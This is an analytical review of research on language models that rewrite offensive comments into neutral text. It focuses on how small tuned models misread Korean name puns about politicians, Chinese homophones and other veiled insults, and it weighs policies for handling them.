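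The study reports that this system detoxified every toxic sentence it detected. However, the classifier found on average only 60% of the toxic sentences in isiXhosa and 76% in Yorùbá, so about 40% and 24% would pass through unchanged. The success on detected sentences is partly by design, because the system returns the human rewrite for any sentence already in its collection. The study shows what is possible with very few resources, but not whether tuning a small model would do better, because it does not compare the system with a tuned or general language model.

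## What tuned models do with name puns and other passages they misread

Jeon and colleagues print their three tuned models' rewrites of four sentences, only one of which contains a name pun. The researchers chose the examples, so the outputs show which errors can happen but not how often.

### The pun and its three rewrites

Korean script writes each syllable as a block, and former President Moon Jae-in's name has three blocks, 문재인 (*mun-jae-in*). Changing the middle vowel from ㅐ to ㅚ gives 문죄인 (*mun-joe-in*), which sounds similar because the new vowel mainly adds a slight "w". But the last two syllables now spell *joein*, an ordinary word for "criminal" or "sinner". The surname stays the same, so a Korean reader recognises both the man and the accusation.

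The pun appears in a comment from the KOLD test set. Jeon and colleagues translate the comment as "Send your family to live in public housing, Moon 'Criminal'." The Korean is more sarcastic, and roughly tells Moon that his own family can go and live there.

The researchers do not explain the taunt, but it probably refers to a dispute from December 2020. Kang Seung-woo (2020) reports in *Moon's remark on rental housing spark debate* that Moon visited a 44-square-metre public rental home and appeared to agree that it was big enough for a couple with two children. The president's spokesman said Moon had been asking a question. Critics were not satisfied, and one petitioner demanded that Moon's retirement home be no larger than 19 square metres. Choi reports in *"Ni-ga Gara Gonggongimdae" to Yoo Seung-min* that the opposition politician Yoo Seung-min summed up the anger as "You go to public rental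 housing". The KOLD comment makes nearly the same point.

The three tuned models handled the comment differently.

| Training pairs | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| K/DA | "Send your family to live in public housing, Mr. Moon." |
| Translated CADD | An exact copy of the original, with the pun |
| K-OMG | An exact copy, followed by two new sentences: his parents and relatives should move in first, and public housing does not suit his family |

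Jeon and colleagues count "Mr. Moon" as an appropriate detoxification, and say that the other two models could not understand the pun's meaning in context. Only the K/DA model removed the insult. The K-OMG model made the comment longer and mentioned more of Moon's family. Its additions also contradict the original, which tells the family to move in.

The example is limited evidence that the K/DA training helped, because the researchers do not print the base model's rewrite. If the base model also wrote "Mr. Moon", the training on K/DA pairs made no difference here. The rewrite also does not prove that the K/DA model recognised Moon Jae-in, because a model could have produced the same output from just the surname Moon followed by the word "criminal".

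### What "Mr. Moon" keeps and loses

A reader can check the rewrite by asking who the comment refers to, what it claims about him and how the writer feels about him.

The rewrite makes the person harder to identify, because hundreds of thousands of Koreans have the surname Moon. Everyone reading the comment below an article about the president's visit would still know which Moon the writer meant, but some people reading it in a list of comments without their articles might not. Writing "Moon Jae-in" would have removed the insult just as well and made clear who was meant.

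The original calls Moon a criminal and says he should put his own family in the housing he recommends to others. The rewrite drops the accusation but keeps the second claim word for word.

The rewrite softens the writer's contempt but does not remove it. The K/DA model replaced the pun with 문씨, the surname followed by *-ssi*, which is less respectful than the English "Mr." According to The Korea Herald's *What should we call you, Chun Doo-hwan?* (2024), Koreans consider an official title more respectful, even after the person has left office, and the media conventionally write "former President" before a former leader's name. The broadcaster KBS decided in 2020 to use *-ssi* for Chun Doo-hwan, the military dictator of the 1980s. When a senior journalist there told reporters in January 2024 to restore his title, the main opposition party demanded an apology.

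Kang Juhee reports in *Ha Tae-kyung "Surprised by Media's Use of 'Park Geun-hye-ssi'"* that the lawmaker Ha Tae-kyung objected to a radio host's use of *-ssi* for former President Park Geun-hye. Ha argued that if titles depended on how history judged a president, "Moon Jae-in-ssi" would be justified too. The K/DA rewrite is even blunter because it leaves out the given name, and Koreans mostly use *-ssi* with a bare surname for people of equal or lower standing.

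Some of this remaining disrespect is faithful to the original, because the writer was angry with Moon and a rewrite that addressed him as "Mr. President" would have misrepresented that. But a moderator who saw only the English translation would think the rewrite is more polite than it is.

The taunt about housing may also offend people other than Moon. According to Choi, when Yoo told the government to go and live in public rental housing, the ruling party replied that such housing is somebody's home. None of the three rewrites addresses this, and a rewrite probably could not do so without removing the writer's main point.

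### Was the accusation an insult or a political opinion?

The K/DA model was right to drop "criminal" only if the word served to offend and was not part of the message.

The word "criminal" was arguably just part of the offence, since the comment uses it as a nickname and doesn't name a crime or give any evidence. The consistency guide that Jeon and colleagues used allows added insults, and by the same logic a rewrite can drop "criminal" and still be consistent.

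A website may also have legal reasons to remove such accusations. The newspaper Asia Economy reported that Seoul police referred a person to prosecutors on charges of defaming Moon. The suspect had allegedly handed out leaflets in 2019 that called Moon a "dog of North Korea" and claimed that his ancestors had collaborated with Japan.

On the other hand, Moon's opponents openly made the same accusation as a political charge. Yoon, in *Gwak Sang-do*, quotes the opposition lawmaker Gwak, who wrote on Facebook in February 2020, "I am confused whether he is a president or a criminal," because he alleged that the president's office had interfered in a mayoral election. A reader who shared that view could have meant "criminal" seriously. If so, the rewrite turns an accusation against the head of state into a complaint about housing. Experts cited by Asia Economy on the leaflet case warned that a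 president's lawsuit against a citizen could infringe on freedom of expression. A program that silently deletes accusations against politicians raises a similar concern, and El-Haj's warning about oversanitising political speech applies here.

Gwak's post shows that people can make the accusation without the pun. A rewriting model could do the same, for example with "Moon Jae-in, I consider you a criminal; send your own family to live in public housing." That keeps everything the writer said but turns a jeer into a direct, unsupported accusation of crime, which the writer may not have intended and a website may not want to publish.

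Dropping the accusation seems the better choice for this comment, because the taunt about housing makes sense without it. The K/DA rewrite is therefore reasonable here, apart from the missing given name. But replacing every name pun with a surname would be a bad general rule. In a comment such as "Moon 'Criminal' must resign", the accusation is the reason for the demand, and "Mr. Moon must resign" omits it.

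### Six things a model can do with a name pun

The three rewrites show three outcomes, and at least three more are conceivable. In the table, "documented" means that Jeon and colleagues print an example. The wording for outcomes marked "possible" is invented.

| Outcome | What becomes of "Moon 'Criminal'" | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | It stays as it is | Documented (CADD model) |
| Embellished | It stays, and the model adds new content | Documented (K-OMG model) |
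| Reduced to a surname | "Mr. Moon" | Documented (K/DA model) |
| Restored to the real name | "Moon Jae-in" | Possible |
| Read literally | "Moon, who is a criminal" | Possible |
| Deleted | The name disappears | Possible |

Restoring the real name is usually the safest way to remove the insult, because it makes clear who is meant. But if the model inserts the wrong name, as in the invented "Robin Crane" rewrite, the error is serious and harder to spot than a copied pun, because the sentence looks normal.

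A literal reading would lose the wordplay and leave only the accusation. A Korean reader can take the pun as a jibe, but "Moon, who is a criminal" reads like a statement of fact. A model could also misread the surname, because *mun* is an ordinary Korean word for "door".

Deleting the pun could change whom the comment seems to address, even though the rest of the sentence contains no swearing. The word "you" follows the pun, so without the name, "send your family to live in public housing" could seem to be aimed at whoever posted the previous comment. The rewrite could then start a quarrel between the two users.

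A single rewrite can also combine these outcomes. The K-OMG model copied the pun and embellished the comment, and another model might restore the name but add a new criticism.

### The other published rewrites

The tuned models also misread parts of the remaining three sentences, which contain no name puns. One is a comment from BEEP, the entertainment-news test set, and the other two come from K/DA's test portion. The table paraphrases the longer sentences.

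| Original | K/DA model | K-OMG model | CADD model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ex-girlfriend keeps texting, which infuriates the writer, who asks whether she is an attention-seeking loser | "My ex-girlfriend keeps texting me." | She keeps texting, which is annoying, and people like this are irritating | She keeps texting, which is annoying; is she an attention-seeker? |
| The writer plans to buy a crappy car and drive around like a loser | The writer has to buy a car and "live the dream" | Somebody without a car is buying and driving a crappy one | The writer plans to rent a car and drive around in it, and has to drive it because it is rented |
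| "Filthy leftists who only care about money" | "Pitiful people who only care about money" | "Filthy left-wing politicians who crave money and power" | "We are rich people who love money" |

In the first example, the K/DA model removed the insult but also the writer's annoyance at unwanted messages, which offends nobody. (The Korean verb ending does carry a hint of complaint that the translation loses.) The K/DA model is better overall, but the K-OMG model's version is arguably better here, because it keeps the irritation and no longer calls her a loser or an attention-seeker. On average, tuning on the K-OMG pairs barely improved on the base model.

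All three models failed on the passage about the car. The K/DA model changed the writer's attitude from self-mockery to ambition, the K-OMG model's output was contradictory, and the CADD model added a rental that wasn't in the original and stopped in the middle of a word. The failures are partly due to the original, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote in barely intelligible Korean, with a slang word for a fool attached directly to the word for "car".

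"Live the dream" may also be less of an error than it looks. Jeon and colleagues do not print the neutral half of this pair. If the neutral sentence was about dreaming of a car, the model gave roughly the expected answer, and the fault is that the two sentences say different things. Either way, someone who had posted the offensive version would find their meaning reversed.

The models failed most clearly on the comment about leftists, because its meaning is plain. It uses a slur that combines "left" with a word for "red", and claims that these people care only about money. The K/DA model kept the claim about money but left out whom it was about. It also replaced disgust with pity, but calling people pitiful is still an insult. The K-OMG model sensibly replaced the slur with an ordinary word meaning "left-wing", but it kept "filthy", narrowed the target to politicians and added a desire for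 power.

The CADD model rewrote an attack on greed as a celebration of wealth and presented the writer as wealthy. The published translation strengthens this by adding "Money is the best!!!", which has no counterpart in the Korean output. No classifier would flag the rewrite, because it contains nothing offensive. Only a comparison with the original shows that the model attributed to the writer a view the writer never expressed.

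None of the models wrote the obvious alternative, "Leftists only care about money," which would keep the target and the claim. Some moderators would still reject it as a hostile generalisation.

In both political examples, the K/DA model made the target vaguer, changing Moon Jae-in to a Mr. Moon and leftists to people. Two sentences are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer would have good reason to check for one, because an attack with no clear target is usually less offensive and would score better on measures of offensiveness. Making the target vaguer should lower the consistency score, yet the K/DA model had the best average consistency of the models tested on BEEP.

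### Misreading text that contains no offence

A model can fail because it misreads a sentence or because it edits the sentence badly. To test reading on its own, Lee and colleagues had models restore disguised Korean sentences that contained nothing offensive. The disguises followed the same rules as in their detoxification test. One of these rules replaces the vowel inside a syllable, the kind of change that creates the Moon pun.

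The researchers compared the restored sentences with the originals using chrF, which suits this task because the goal is to recover the exact text.

| Reader | chrF, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Three native Korean speakers, on average | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with five examples | 52.6 |
| Bllossom, tuned | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 36.3 |
| EXAONE 3.5, tuned | 34.4 |

Even after training on thousands of disguised sentences, the small models recovered far less of the text than native speakers, who worked on 500 samples from the test set. But each sentence combined two to four kinds of disguise, so a familiar name with one changed vowel should be easier to recover.

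Lee and colleagues also tested the models on 144 disguised reviews that real users had written on Agoda, Google Maps and similar sites. The tuned models' scores fell to between 22 and 31. They still scored higher than the same models without tuning, so some of what they had learned carried over.

Name puns differ from most disguised insults because restoring the normal spelling removes the insult. When a model restores the spelling of a disguised swear word, it still has to remove the word. A model that could reliably restore names would therefore mainly have to decide what to do with the accusation.

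### A Chinese test of tone, homophones and dialogue

Chinese offers a broader test of veiled offence because internet users often hide insults in homophones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, included such homophones in ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset of 1,556 offensive Chinese texts with neutral rewrites. They used it to test 17 models, counting one twice because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models received the same instruction, and none had been tuned for the task. The results therefore show which passages are difficult, but not how tuning would affect performance on them.

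The researchers wanted rewrites that remove the offence and keep the emotion. A customer furious about a late delivery should still sound furious, without calling anybody an idiot. The model Qwen-Max drafted rewrites for 5,132 candidate texts, and three native speakers reviewed them. The reviewers accepted 482 drafts as written and corrected 1,085. They judged another 709 of the texts inoffensive and discarded 2,856 as too toxic. A final check removed 11 more.

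This selection limits what we can learn about name puns from the dataset. The researchers excluded hate speech and targeted personal attacks, and kept texts whose offence came mostly from strong emotion. They would probably have excluded a comment that calls a president a criminal.

A classifier then labeled each model's rewrites as toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the percentage labeled non-toxic for seven of the models, including three small ones. The column for all texts also includes 49 texts with offensive emojis.

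| Model | All 1,556 texts | 819 ordinary sentences | 39 with homophones | 615 single-turn dialogues | 34 multi-turn dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 97 | 82 | 80 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen-Max | 84 | 93 | 69 | 77 | 56 |
| GPT-o1 | 73 | 90 | 46 | 55 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 90 | 69 | 57 | 41 |
| Llama3-8B | 74 | 76 | 59 | 76 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68 | 78 | 59 | 59 | 32 |

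Every model in the table did worse on homophones than on ordinary sentences, but the small models were not consistently worse than the large ones. Qwen3-8B tied with the much larger Qwen-Max, and all three small models beat GPT-o1. With only 39 texts, one text changes a model's score by more than 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 27 of them, or 69%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%.

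The judging was also unreliable. Wang and colleagues used a second classifier to sort rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite. Of GPT-4o's 39 rewrites of the homophone texts, the first classifier labelled seven toxic and the second labelled 16. They disagreed even though both were trained partly on ToxiRewriteCN, which gave them an unusual advantage on this test. The results support the claim that homophones make rewriting harder, but they don't support a ranking of the models.

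Model size mattered more for removing offensive words that annotators had marked. Across the whole dataset, the four small models removed 73% to 84% of these words, while the larger models removed 88% to 98%.

Dialogues were difficult because the offence can depend on what somebody said earlier. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell for all models from single-turn to multi-turn dialogues, but their figures show DeepSeek-R1 scoring 76% on both. There were 34 multi-turn dialogues, so that result could easily be luck. Qwen3-4B's drop from 59% to 32% is harder to explain that way.

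The models made two opposite errors of tone. Some left the offence in place, and others replaced anger with the language of customer service. According to the second classifier, Llama3-8B made 22% of its rewrites too polite, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B instead left a third of its rewrites toxic. Large models can also be too polite, as DeepSeek-R1 was in 21% of its rewrites. In the multi-turn dialogues, a smaller Llama model with three billion parameters made 16 of its 34 rewrites too polite. It scored rather well for non-toxicity there, at 65%, but preserved less of the content than any other model.

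People seem to dislike the polite versions. Wang and colleagues showed annotators 100 pairs of rewrites by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each with one rewrite that kept the original tone and one that was overly polite. The annotators preferred the one that kept the tone in 79 pairs and the polite one in 21. The wording of the question favoured this result, since annotators were asked which version better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity. Only three pairs involved homophones, so the result is weak evidence about puns, but it suggests that a reader might prefer the K-OMG model's annoyed ex-boyfriend to the K/DA model's calm one.

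## Why small models misread name puns

To understand the pun on Moon Jae-in, a Korean reader has to recognize the real name in the altered one, know who Moon is, notice the word for "criminal", and judge that the change is a deliberate insult, not a typo. A model could fail at any of these steps, and if it copies the pun into its rewrite, the output doesn't show which step failed.

No published experiment separates these steps in a model tuned to rewrite offensive text, so the evidence is indirect and comes from related tasks, such as restoring disguised spellings and explaining jokes.

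| What the reader does | In the Moon pun | Evidence that small models fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the real name | 문죄인 sounds like 문재인 | Indirect but fairly strong |
| Knows the person | Moon was president from 2017 to 2022 | Absent |
| Sees the second meaning | *Joein* means "criminal" | Indirect, from English puns |
| Judges that it is an insult | The rest of the comment is a taunt | Indirect and weak |

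### One vowel inside a syllable block

The block 재 (*jae*) combines the consonant ㅈ with the vowel ㅐ, and 죄 (*joe*) combines the same consonant with ㅚ. *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words* (2024) points out that anyone with elementary Korean can tell which letters a block contains. A language model has to learn both which blocks make up a word and which letters make up each block.

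The model has to learn it because its input doesn't show the letters. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, gives each Korean block a single number, according to the formula

number = 44,032 + (initial consonant × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final consonant

In Unicode, the consonant ㅈ counts as 12, ㅐ as 1, ㅚ as 11 and a missing final consonant as 0, so 재 is 51,116 and 죄 is 51,396. A program could work backwards from these numbers to find that the blocks differ only in their vowel. A language model normally receives token numbers instead, which are arbitrary labels. Some models break rare characters into bytes, but that hardly helps, because each block takes three bytes in UTF-8 and 재 and 죄 share only the first, which about 4,000 other blocks also have.

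A model can still learn the connection indirectly, such as from common misspellings in its training text. But tokenization may also obscure the name. A model trained on Korean news could well have a token for all or most of 문재인, while the altered form might split into 문, an ordinary syllable, and 죄인, the usual word for "criminal". The model would then have more trouble recognizing the name than the accusation. Running the K/DA model's tokenizer on both spellings would show whether it splits them this way.

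Not every failure comes from trouble with letters, however. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) extended an English test of character understanding to other languages and writing systems. They found that models had difficulty with characters in English, but that some other languages showed problems with whole words, and some showed no problems at all.

### Restoring disguised Korean

The closest Korean evidence is the test in which Lee and colleagues had people and models restore disguised but inoffensive sentences. The small models had low chrF scores, and their BERTScores, which allow for paraphrase, make it unlikely that they had paraphrased the sentences correctly.

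| Reader | BERTScore | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Three native Korean speakers, on average | 95.64 | 82.13 |
| GPT-4.1 with five examples | 87.22 | 52.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 77.90 | 36.32 |

A BERTScore of 77.90 is best compared with a baseline of about 60, not zero, because an output with almost nothing in common with the right answer can still score that high. Without tuning or examples, the small model EXAONE 3.5 scored 60.60, while its chrF was only 7.64. From that baseline, the tuned Qwen model covered about half the distance to the human readers, and GPT-4.1 covered about three quarters.

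Altered sounds may not be the hardest of these disguises for models. Lee and colleagues also tuned HateBERT, a small classifier, to label disguised sentences as toxic or neutral. It mislabeled 27% of the sentences with altered sounds, 29% of those with look-alike characters or foreign scripts, 35% of those with scrambled syllables or spacing, and 36% of those with inserted symbols. These figures are an imperfect guide, because every sentence had at least two kinds of disguise, so the categories overlap, and a classifier can get the label right without working out the words.

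A name pun could also be harder for a model to interpret than these disguises. Most of the disguises produce nonsense, which shows that something needs repair, but the Moon pun produces a real word in a sentence that is already angry, so the text gives less indication of another reading.

Such puns are easy to invent in Korean. Lee and colleagues explain that Korean syllables are built from a small set of interchangeable parts, so they have many near-homophones, and a writer can change one part while keeping the overall sound.

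### Finding the word behind a pun

Tests on puns are closer to the task, because the altered word is supposed to mean something. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) gave models 1,684 Chinese sentences, each containing a pun that sounds exactly like another expression. The models had to find the pun and recover the expression behind it. The researchers removed puns that needed specialised knowledge, such as pop culture, so the test mostly covers sound rather than knowledge of people. In a separate question, they asked for the pun's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters.

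| Model | Found the pun (%) | Gave its pronunciation (%) | Recovered the intended expression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 90.0 | 69.0 | 15.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 94.7 | 82.2 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 86.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5 | 94.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 81.3 |

Small models were almost as good as large ones at finding the odd word, but much worse at working out what it stood for. Native speakers got nearly everything right, though only three students took the test and each answered a small sample.

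Not knowing the pronunciation explains only part of the problem. When given the pinyin, Qwen3-8B found the intended expression 59.1% of the time. When it answered directly, it succeeded on 34.5% of the sentences. Multiplying its success rates for finding the pun, writing out the pronunciation and finding a match suggests it would have succeeded on about 49% by taking those steps in order.

The gap was much wider when the researchers respelled familiar four-character idioms with other characters that sound the same, which leaves a meaningless string. Qwen3-8B recovered 15.2% of the idioms directly, but its success rates for the separate steps multiply to 79%. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised the direct figure to 56.3%. Reasoning helped less with the puns, raising the figure from 34.5% to 42.2%.

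Yue and colleagues suggest that models link words that sound alike through a written form of the pronunciation, whereas people link them directly. If that is right, detoxification training puts a small model at a disadvantage, because the training pairs teach it to write the neutral sentence without first spelling out how a name sounds.

The finding may not fully apply to Korean, because Korean letters record sound, while Chinese characters give little reliable information about it. Yue and colleagues think a separate pronunciation step may be unnecessary in languages with regular alphabetic spelling. For Korean, that would depend on whether the model has learned which letters its tokens contain.

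English puns show a similar gap between small and large models. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,098 puns based on sound. Given a sentence and the pun word in it, such as "sail", the model had to name the word it suggested, such as "sale". The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got an F1 score of 37.5, compared with 74.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, 79.5 for GPT-4o and 80.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.5-27B is about four times as large as the Qwen2.5 model but also from a later generation, so size alone may not explain its lead.

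To find out why the smallest Qwen model failed, the researchers measured how much its wrong answers sounded like the pun, using the formula

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one series of sounds into the other) / (length of the longer series)

Many of the model's wrong answers had low similarity in sound to the pun, so they could not have been the words the joke was playing on. The Moon pun would score high on this measure. If the new vowel only adds a "w", the real name has seven sounds and the altered one has eight, so the single change gives a similarity of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. A model that could compare sounds should therefore be able to suggest the real name from sound alone.

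When Su and colleagues supplied a list of similar-sounding words, the small model's score rose from 37.5 to 59.2. This supports the view that finding a sound-alike is a large part of the problem, but the gain probably overstates how large. The paper describes offering the list only after a wrong first answer, so the second attempt could raise the score but not lower it. The model also often chose the wrong word from the list.

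Processing speech may not be enough for a model to understand a pun either. *Words at Play* (2026) tested models that process speech, and some matched people on certain pun tasks but were far behind them at inferring the intended word. The comparison with people used only 60 examples per task.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. *PunGraph* dates from September 2026, but the most capable models it compares include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The results are evidence about small models and the effect of size, but they don't show what the best current models can do.

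### Seeing both meanings

To understand the pun 문죄인, a model has to recognize both Moon Jae-in's name and the word "criminal". If it recognizes only the name, it would treat the spelling as a typo and correct it, which removes the insult by accident. It could also recognize only "criminal" and miss the name.

Su and colleagues tested this ability with 1,298 English puns that depend on one word having two meanings, not on how words sound. The model had to explain both meanings.

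| Model | Both meanings right (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7 | 90.8 |
| MiniCPM-8.7B | 40.7 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 98.5 |

The small models nearly always found one meaning and usually missed the other. The researchers counted an explanation as right if it was similar enough to a reference, so some explanations may have failed only because they were clumsily worded. But that should affect both columns about equally, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

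A detoxification model doesn't have to explain anything, and the word *joein* is much plainer than the second meaning of most English jokes. So with the Moon pun, the model seems more likely to miss the name than the accusation. That could change for a pun that hides rarer slang.

Models can also label text as a pun when it isn't one. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) spoiled 200 English puns by replacing the key word. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on", and one spoiled version ends in "brag gone". The seven models tested were all larger than the small models discussed here. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement. It rejected 59% when the replacement was a synonym of the hidden word, such as "prolong" for "drag on".

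Familiar phrasing also misled the models. Many English puns follow a formula, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". When the researchers wrote sentences that used such formulas without a pun, the models often labelled them as puns. Precision, the share of sentences labelled as puns that really were puns, was 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on an older test.

These results make a single success with a famous pun hard to interpret. If Moon's critics used 문죄인 often enough online, a model could have learned it as another name for Moon without connecting the sounds. It might then handle this pun correctly but fail on a new one built the same way. A model that relies on resemblance could also wrongly change a friendly nickname into something the writer didn't mean.

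### Knowing the person

A small model can use a pun's sound to identify a name only if it has learned that name. Moon was president for five years, and Saltlux trained the K/DA study's base model on Korean news, among other text, so his name almost certainly appeared many times in the training data. A city councillor's name would probably appear less often. None of the pun tests measures how many politicians a small model can identify, or whether it can still identify them when their names are altered.

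Computer scientists have studied how to recover altered names since 2013, when research on Chinese social media introduced the term "entity morphs" for them. For example, users avoiding censorship called the politician Bo Xilai "Peace West King", which sounds little like his name. The early method searched posts and news from the same period for a real person whose contexts and connections resembled those of the altered name. A name pun provides another clue because it still sounds like the original. The early work used purpose-built ranking programs, so it shows which information helps recover a name but doesn't test whether a small language model has learned that information.

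More recent Korean comments show how much a reader may need to know. Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, collected 9.28 million comments on political news from 2024. They also printed some comments from early 2025 that they had used as examples in their language model prompts, and at least three of these contain altered names.

| Altered form | What it refers to | What the reader has to know |
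|---|---|---|
| 리재명 (*Ri Jae-myeong*) | Lee Jae-myung, then opposition leader | North Koreans write this surname with an initial "r", so the spelling hints at sympathy with the North |
| 윤수괴 (*Yun su-goe*) | President Yoon Suk-yeol | *Sugoe* means "ringleader", here of the alleged insurrection through martial law |
| 더듬이당 (*Deodeumi-dang*) | The Democratic Party, whose Korean name begins with *Deobureo* | *Deodeumi* suggests somebody who stammers |

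The form *Ri Jae-myeong* contains no insulting word. A model could restore the usual spelling without detecting that the writer had accused Lee of anything. The paper's English translation uses "Lee Jae-myung", which also loses the hint.

*Yun su-goe* is hard to recognize by sound because it keeps only the surname and the following "s" of Yoon's name, so the reader also needs to know the news. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, but the Korean text used to train the K/DA study's base model goes up to 2023. That model might identify Yoon as president and still fail to connect him with the word "ringleader". Political nicknames like this appear within days of an event, so a model's coverage of them starts going out of date as soon as its training ends.

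Yu and colleagues did not test any of this. They asked models whether each comment was offensive, not whom it was about, and a model can label a comment offensive for its tone without recognising anyone in it. Their examples show that current political comments contain altered names, but not how often models misread them.

### What the comment leaves out

The comment about Moon appeared under an article or a video, but a model that receives only the comment lacks that context. *KOLD*, which introduced the dataset containing the comment, offers some evidence of how much the context matters. The researchers trained the same classifier with and without the titles of the articles and videos.

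| What the classifier had to predict | F1 without title | F1 with title |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the comment is offensive | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Whether it targets a person, a group, something else or nobody | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Which group it targets | 42.8 | 55.9 |

The article title made a large difference only to identifying the group. Annotators found no words naming the target in 55.1% of the offensive comments about a group. For example, one commenter on an article about Islam in Korea wrote of not caring what "they" believe, and the original Korean omits even that pronoun.

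This evidence concerns groups such as Muslims or feminists, and the classifier never had to identify an individual. Name puns also differ because the comment does name its target, in altered form. A title could still help. If it included "Moon Jae-in", the input would contain the correct spelling. A title about the president's visit to a rental flat would explain why the writer tells him to send his own family to live in one.

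Background information does not always help. Yu and colleagues had three small Korean models judge whether political comments were offensive. When they added a three-sentence summary of the accompanying article to the instruction, F1 fell from 84.98 to 81.45. They suggest that the article's content may have biased the models, and that political comments often reflect the commenter's ideology more than the article.

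The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because titles barely improved the detection of offence in *KOLD* either, and Yu and colleagues asked only about offence. Their result is also fragile. With the summaries, F1 fell but accuracy rose slightly, from 89.54% to 89.86%. The "correct" labels came from a vote among the automatic methods themselves, and when people labelled 120 of the comments, the instruction-based models' combined label matched theirs on only 55%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that an article would make it harder for a model to work out whom a comment is about.

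A model also has to use context to decide whether the altered name is an insult. The best evidence that models have trouble with this again comes from English. Zangari and Marcuzzo hired five native speakers to examine 80 wrong answers from each of three large models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 errors, the model had relied on a meaning that the rest of the sentence did not support, and in 50 it had paired words that did not look or sound enough alike. Llama 3.3 made these mistakes in 49 and 39 of its errors, and DeepSeek-R1 in 50 and 27. However, judging whether a joke works is a different task from judging whether a nickname is hostile. In the Moon comment, the taunt that follows makes the hostility obvious, so recognizing it is probably the easiest part of interpreting that pun.

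### Failing to read the pun or failing to rewrite it

A model may understand a pun and still copy it. Tuning rewards copying, puns are probably rare in the training pairs, and the other names in those pairs presumably stay unchanged. Jeon and colleagues say that the models tuned on K-OMG and translated CADD could not understand the Moon pun in context, but the outputs show only that the models left the pun in.

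The K/DA model's success is just as ambiguous, because a model could write "Mr. Moon" without identifying the former president. The missing given name is consistent with that, but also with a model that identified him and used a short form.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the input one piece at a time. They could give a tuned model the original comment, the same comment with a note that 문죄인 refers to Moon Jae-in, and the comment with a note that the altered name also calls him a criminal. If the first note led the model to write the correct name, the model had been unable to recover the name on its own. If only the second note changed the rewrite, the model had probably missed the insult. If the model copied the pun despite both notes, the problem would be in rewriting rather than reading. Running the same inputs through the base model would show whether tuning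 had caused the problem or failed to fix it.

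## Ways to reduce the errors

Before choosing a technique, a developer has to decide how the program should handle a name pun, such as "Robber Crane should not be in charge of the pension fund," written about a fictional minister named Robert Crane. The program can restore the person's real name, restate the pun's criticism in civil words, or leave the comment alone and flag it.

| Choice | Result |
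|---|---|
| Restore the name | Robert Crane should not be in charge of the pension fund. |
| Keep the criticism | I don't think Robert Crane is honest enough to be in charge of the pension fund. |
| Flag | The comment stays as it is, with a note that "Robber" looks like a play on "Robert". |

Restoring the real name is usually the safest choice, but in the pension comment it also removes the writer's reason, which is that Crane is dishonest. A moderator can check for this by reading the sentence with the real name and asking whether it still makes the writer's point. A complaint that "Robber Crane" has raised bus fares would still make its point.

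The civil version keeps the argument, but the program has to estimate how seriously the writer meant it. For example, "not honest enough" is milder than "robber", while "a thief" would directly accuse the person of a crime. Flagging the pun avoids this estimate but gives a moderator more work. A sensible policy would restore the name by default, offer the civil version when the writer's point depends on the criticism, and flag any pun whose target or meaning is unclear.

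The training pairs, the instruction and the test all have to follow the same policy on what counts as offensive. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes what can happen when that policy is vague. In a manual review of 150 of the system's rewrites in each language, the clearest problems were in Hebrew, where the test data mixed explicit insults with political disapproval and partisan hatred. The model sometimes deleted harmless political criticism and sometimes left hostility in place.

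### Lists and examples in the instruction

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which words are offensive. El Attar and colleagues had a program search each sentence for entries from a word list and add any matches to the instruction, which told the model to remove those expressions but keep the meaning and style close to the original. They compared this with a plain instruction that only asked the model to detoxify the sentence. They tried both instructions on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, and tuned mT5 and Aya-101 separately with each one. The scores are averages over 15 languages, which do not include Korean.

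| Model | Joint score, plain → with list | Non-toxicity | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.59 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| mT5, tuned | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| Aya-101, tuned with LoRA | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.91 |

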